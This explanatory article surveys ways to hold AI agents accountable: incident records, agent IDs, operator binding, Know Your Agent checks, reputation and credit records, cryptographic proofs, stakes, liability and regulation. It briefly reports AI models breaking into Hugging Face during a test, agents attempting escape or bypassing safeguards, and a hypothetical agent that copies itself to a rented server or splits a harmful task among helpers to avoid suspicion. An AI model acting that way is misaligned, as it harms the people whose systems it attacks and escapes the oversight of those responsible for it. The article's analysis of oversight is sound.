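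Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest keeping incident histories at several levels, from one running copy of an AI system to all versions of that system. They compare this to using an aircraft's tail number to look up maintenance records for the aircraft and its parts.

Counting incidents does not explain them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), existing reports rely largely on public information. This leaves out sensitive evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history, which could show whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or followed a hidden command on a website.

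An overseer also needs to know the total number of jobs in which the incidents occurred. Ten leaks would be alarming in 10,000 jobs but might not be in 10 million. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies publish regular "model deployment cards" with figures such as task success, successful attempts to bypass safeguards, and agents' attempts to escape. If the cards also gave the number of jobs, overseers could calculate rates of harm for each model.

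### Agent IDs and operators

Incident records are useful only if investigators can find out which agent caused the harm. *IDs for AI Systems* defines an ID as a unique identifier plus linked information, such as the agent's safety tests, its past incidents, or the agent that created it. Recording the creator matters because an agent could divide a harmful task among helpers it created, none of which would look suspicious alone.

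The proposed ID belongs to an instance, roughly one chat session, and even regenerating a response creates a new instance. This precision helps an investigator, but most instances will end long before they have enough outcomes for a reliable score. A reputation score would have to attach to something longer-lasting, such as the operator or a fixed version of the system.

A bad agent could also present a good agent's ID as its own. Chan and colleagues suggest preventing this by cryptographically binding each ID to the agent's output. They recommend only limited experiments for now. For example, a payment service could slow down agents without IDs instead of blocking them, which harms honest agents much less.

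*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Binding also lets an overseer combine the records of one operator's agents. Six agents with ten jobs each provide 60 outcomes, almost enough for the cut-offs in the table if the operator runs them all the same way. On Moltbook, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* as evidence of fabricated identities, though one person can also run many agents honestly.

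Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a way to combine accountability with privacy, which participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. An operator registers its agent and gets a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. Depending on the risk of the transaction, clients can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's model, test results and authority to spend money.

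These identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each client. This protects privacy, but it stops clients from combining their ratings of an agent unless the registry links the identifiers. Any shared reputation system would therefore have to include the registry.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the workshop with Hadfield and funds *AI Frontiers*, where the article appeared. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins, a co-author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, and a visiting researcher at Google, whose agents such rules would affect.

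### "Know Your Agent" checks

Banks must identify their customers under know-your-customer rules. "Know Your Agent" extends the idea to software that makes payments or enters contracts. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists what a market needs to know about an agent's transaction, including who authorised it, what limits applied, whether the seller delivered, and how an investigator could reconstruct what happened. Most of these questions have factual answers, so a payment company can answer them without estimating a success rate.

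The Agent Name Service is a more general attempt at such checks. It extends the internet's domain name system to agents, and became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026. Sine (2026) explains in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that clients could see who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed.

Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a popular purchasing agent and quietly makes it favour the supplier's own products. A notice of the sale would warn clients at once, whereas ratings would change slowly, if at all. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so the company could profit if agents need registered names.

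Identity checks also change the base rate, though not always for the better. They may keep out operators who fear being traced. But Chan, Wei and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. If bad operators gain the most from a badge and can get it easily, clients should trust agents with the badge less than agents without it.

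### The call for an AI credit record

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Pearl, 2026, *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked*). California sued OpenAI in November. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, argues that the state could sue because the agents had an identifiable owner. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server and controlled its own money might have no such owner. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such an agent, but sees no technical obstacle to one.

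Lopez concludes from the case that an AI credit system is needed. *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* gives the institute's reasoning for such records. People often behave well because a record of misconduct would follow them and make their goals harder to reach, and the institute expects any self-interested system to respond to the same incentive. It adds that an agent with no legitimate way to earn a living has less reason to cooperate.

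The argument is strongest for an agent that plans ahead and needs other people's services. Some language models helped more when their reputation affected future payoffs, but others barely reacted. An ownerless agent would also have to value its old identity more than a new one. Consumer credit records can follow people because lenders know their legal identity, but an ownerless agent has no legal identity.

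A credit record would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. One of the models involved was unreleased, so it had no public history, and the agents were taking part in a test instead of looking for clients. A record of the incident could still be useful if it applied to OpenAI and the models, not just to 700 temporary agents.

The institute also has ties to RNWY, a business that scores agents. RNWY's *You Are Welcome Here* traces the service's origins to the institute and invites agents to build a work history under an identity that they can't transfer. RNWY says taking part costs less than one cent in total, which keeps the service open to honest newcomers but also makes replacement identities cheap. RNWY favours agents with older records, which rewards operators that prepare identities in advance. The ban on transfers also doesn't stop an owner from handing over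 the private key.

### Proofs, stakes and liability instead of scores

Critics of reputation scores would rather check an agent's claims, make its operator put money at risk, or rely on the courts. These methods don't require a long record, so they are attractive for new agents and for rare, severe harm.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is developing proofs for agents that have never dealt with each other. In its example, a supplier's agent proves claims about the company's finances and carbon footprint to a manufacturer's agent without revealing the confidential documents. CCTI hypothesises that such proofs will lead to more agreements. The centre has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, and its funding depends on interest in this approach.

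Proofs help most with the problems that reputation scores are worst at detecting. If an operator charges for a strong model and runs a slightly worse one, ratings may take thousands of jobs to reveal the fraud, while a proof of which model ran could reveal it on the first job. The text of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's website lists cryptographic proofs of a model's computation, attestations from secure hardware, and repeated runs backed by stakes as alternatives to client feedback. But the right model can still mistranslate a contract, and a proof of how it ran would not reveal the error. Repeated runs are also hard to judge when the same agent can give a different answer each time.

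Stakes and insurance compensate for harm rather than predict it. Fortune (2026) describes an open standard from the company T54 Labs that applies escrow, insurance and clearing-house methods to agents' transactions. Its founder, Chandler Fang, argues that the financial system can deal with autonomous agents only by passing all liability back to a human. The company has an obvious interest in persuading others of this.

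An insurer faces the same statistical problem as any other overseer. If an agent could cause a $1 million loss, then even after 30,000 clean jobs the insurer can't rule out an expected loss of just under $100 per job. A cautious insurer might charge nearly that much even if the agent is safe. Unlike a registry that publishes scores, the insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to pay for audits.

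Liability makes the operator pay after someone proves harm. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes the legal principle as largely undisputed, because agents are not legal persons and the law attributes their actions to their owners. Unlike the loss of a reputation, damages can exceed everything the operator would have earned from future business. Liability deters cheating if:

gain from cheating once ≤ probability of having to pay × damages

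If victims trace and prove one leak in ten, damages have to be at least ten times the gain to deter leaking. They won't deter it if nobody discovers the leak, or if the operator can't be found or can't afford to pay. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that making agents legal persons could let people avoid liability by shifting it to an agent. An agent-run company with $10,000 in assets could lose at most $10,000 to a $1 million claim.

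The case against relying on scores is convincing for severe harm, because nobody can wait for 30,000 clean jobs before deciding whether an agent may handle confidential contracts. The case is weaker for everyday quality, because no client will sue over a bad $20 translation and no proof can yet show that a translation reads well. Scores can also support the other methods. For example, an insurer can use them to decide which agents to inspect first.

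### What regulators and standards bodies require

Some existing rules that aren't about reputation also apply to agents. Know-your-customer rules, for example, make agents that use bank accounts traceable to someone. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure when people are dealing with an AI system. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that people may still not know which system they are dealing with, so disclosure alone doesn't let them look up its record.

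The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing standards and guidance for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported the start of this programme in February. The law firm Pillsbury describes a NIST concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, as well as plans for meetings with the finance, health care and education sectors. NIST was still publishing a series on agent identity in the autumn, which included *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

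The US government hasn't solved the problem for its own agents either. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity and called for digital IDs, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Lawmakers have focused on liability. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The bill would punish proven harm, so it wouldn't require anyone to calculate a reputation score.

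Payment companies are introducing their own checks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. This helps establish who authorised a payment, but not whether the agent chose well.

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute examined what a shared reputation system for agents would need. It would have to resist fake identities. It would also have to reward people for reporting bad experiences, because language models that summarise feedback tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found that no deployed system met either requirement as of August 2026. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. They suggest that a government-funded standards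 body could do this, because no single company has the authority to do it for everyone.
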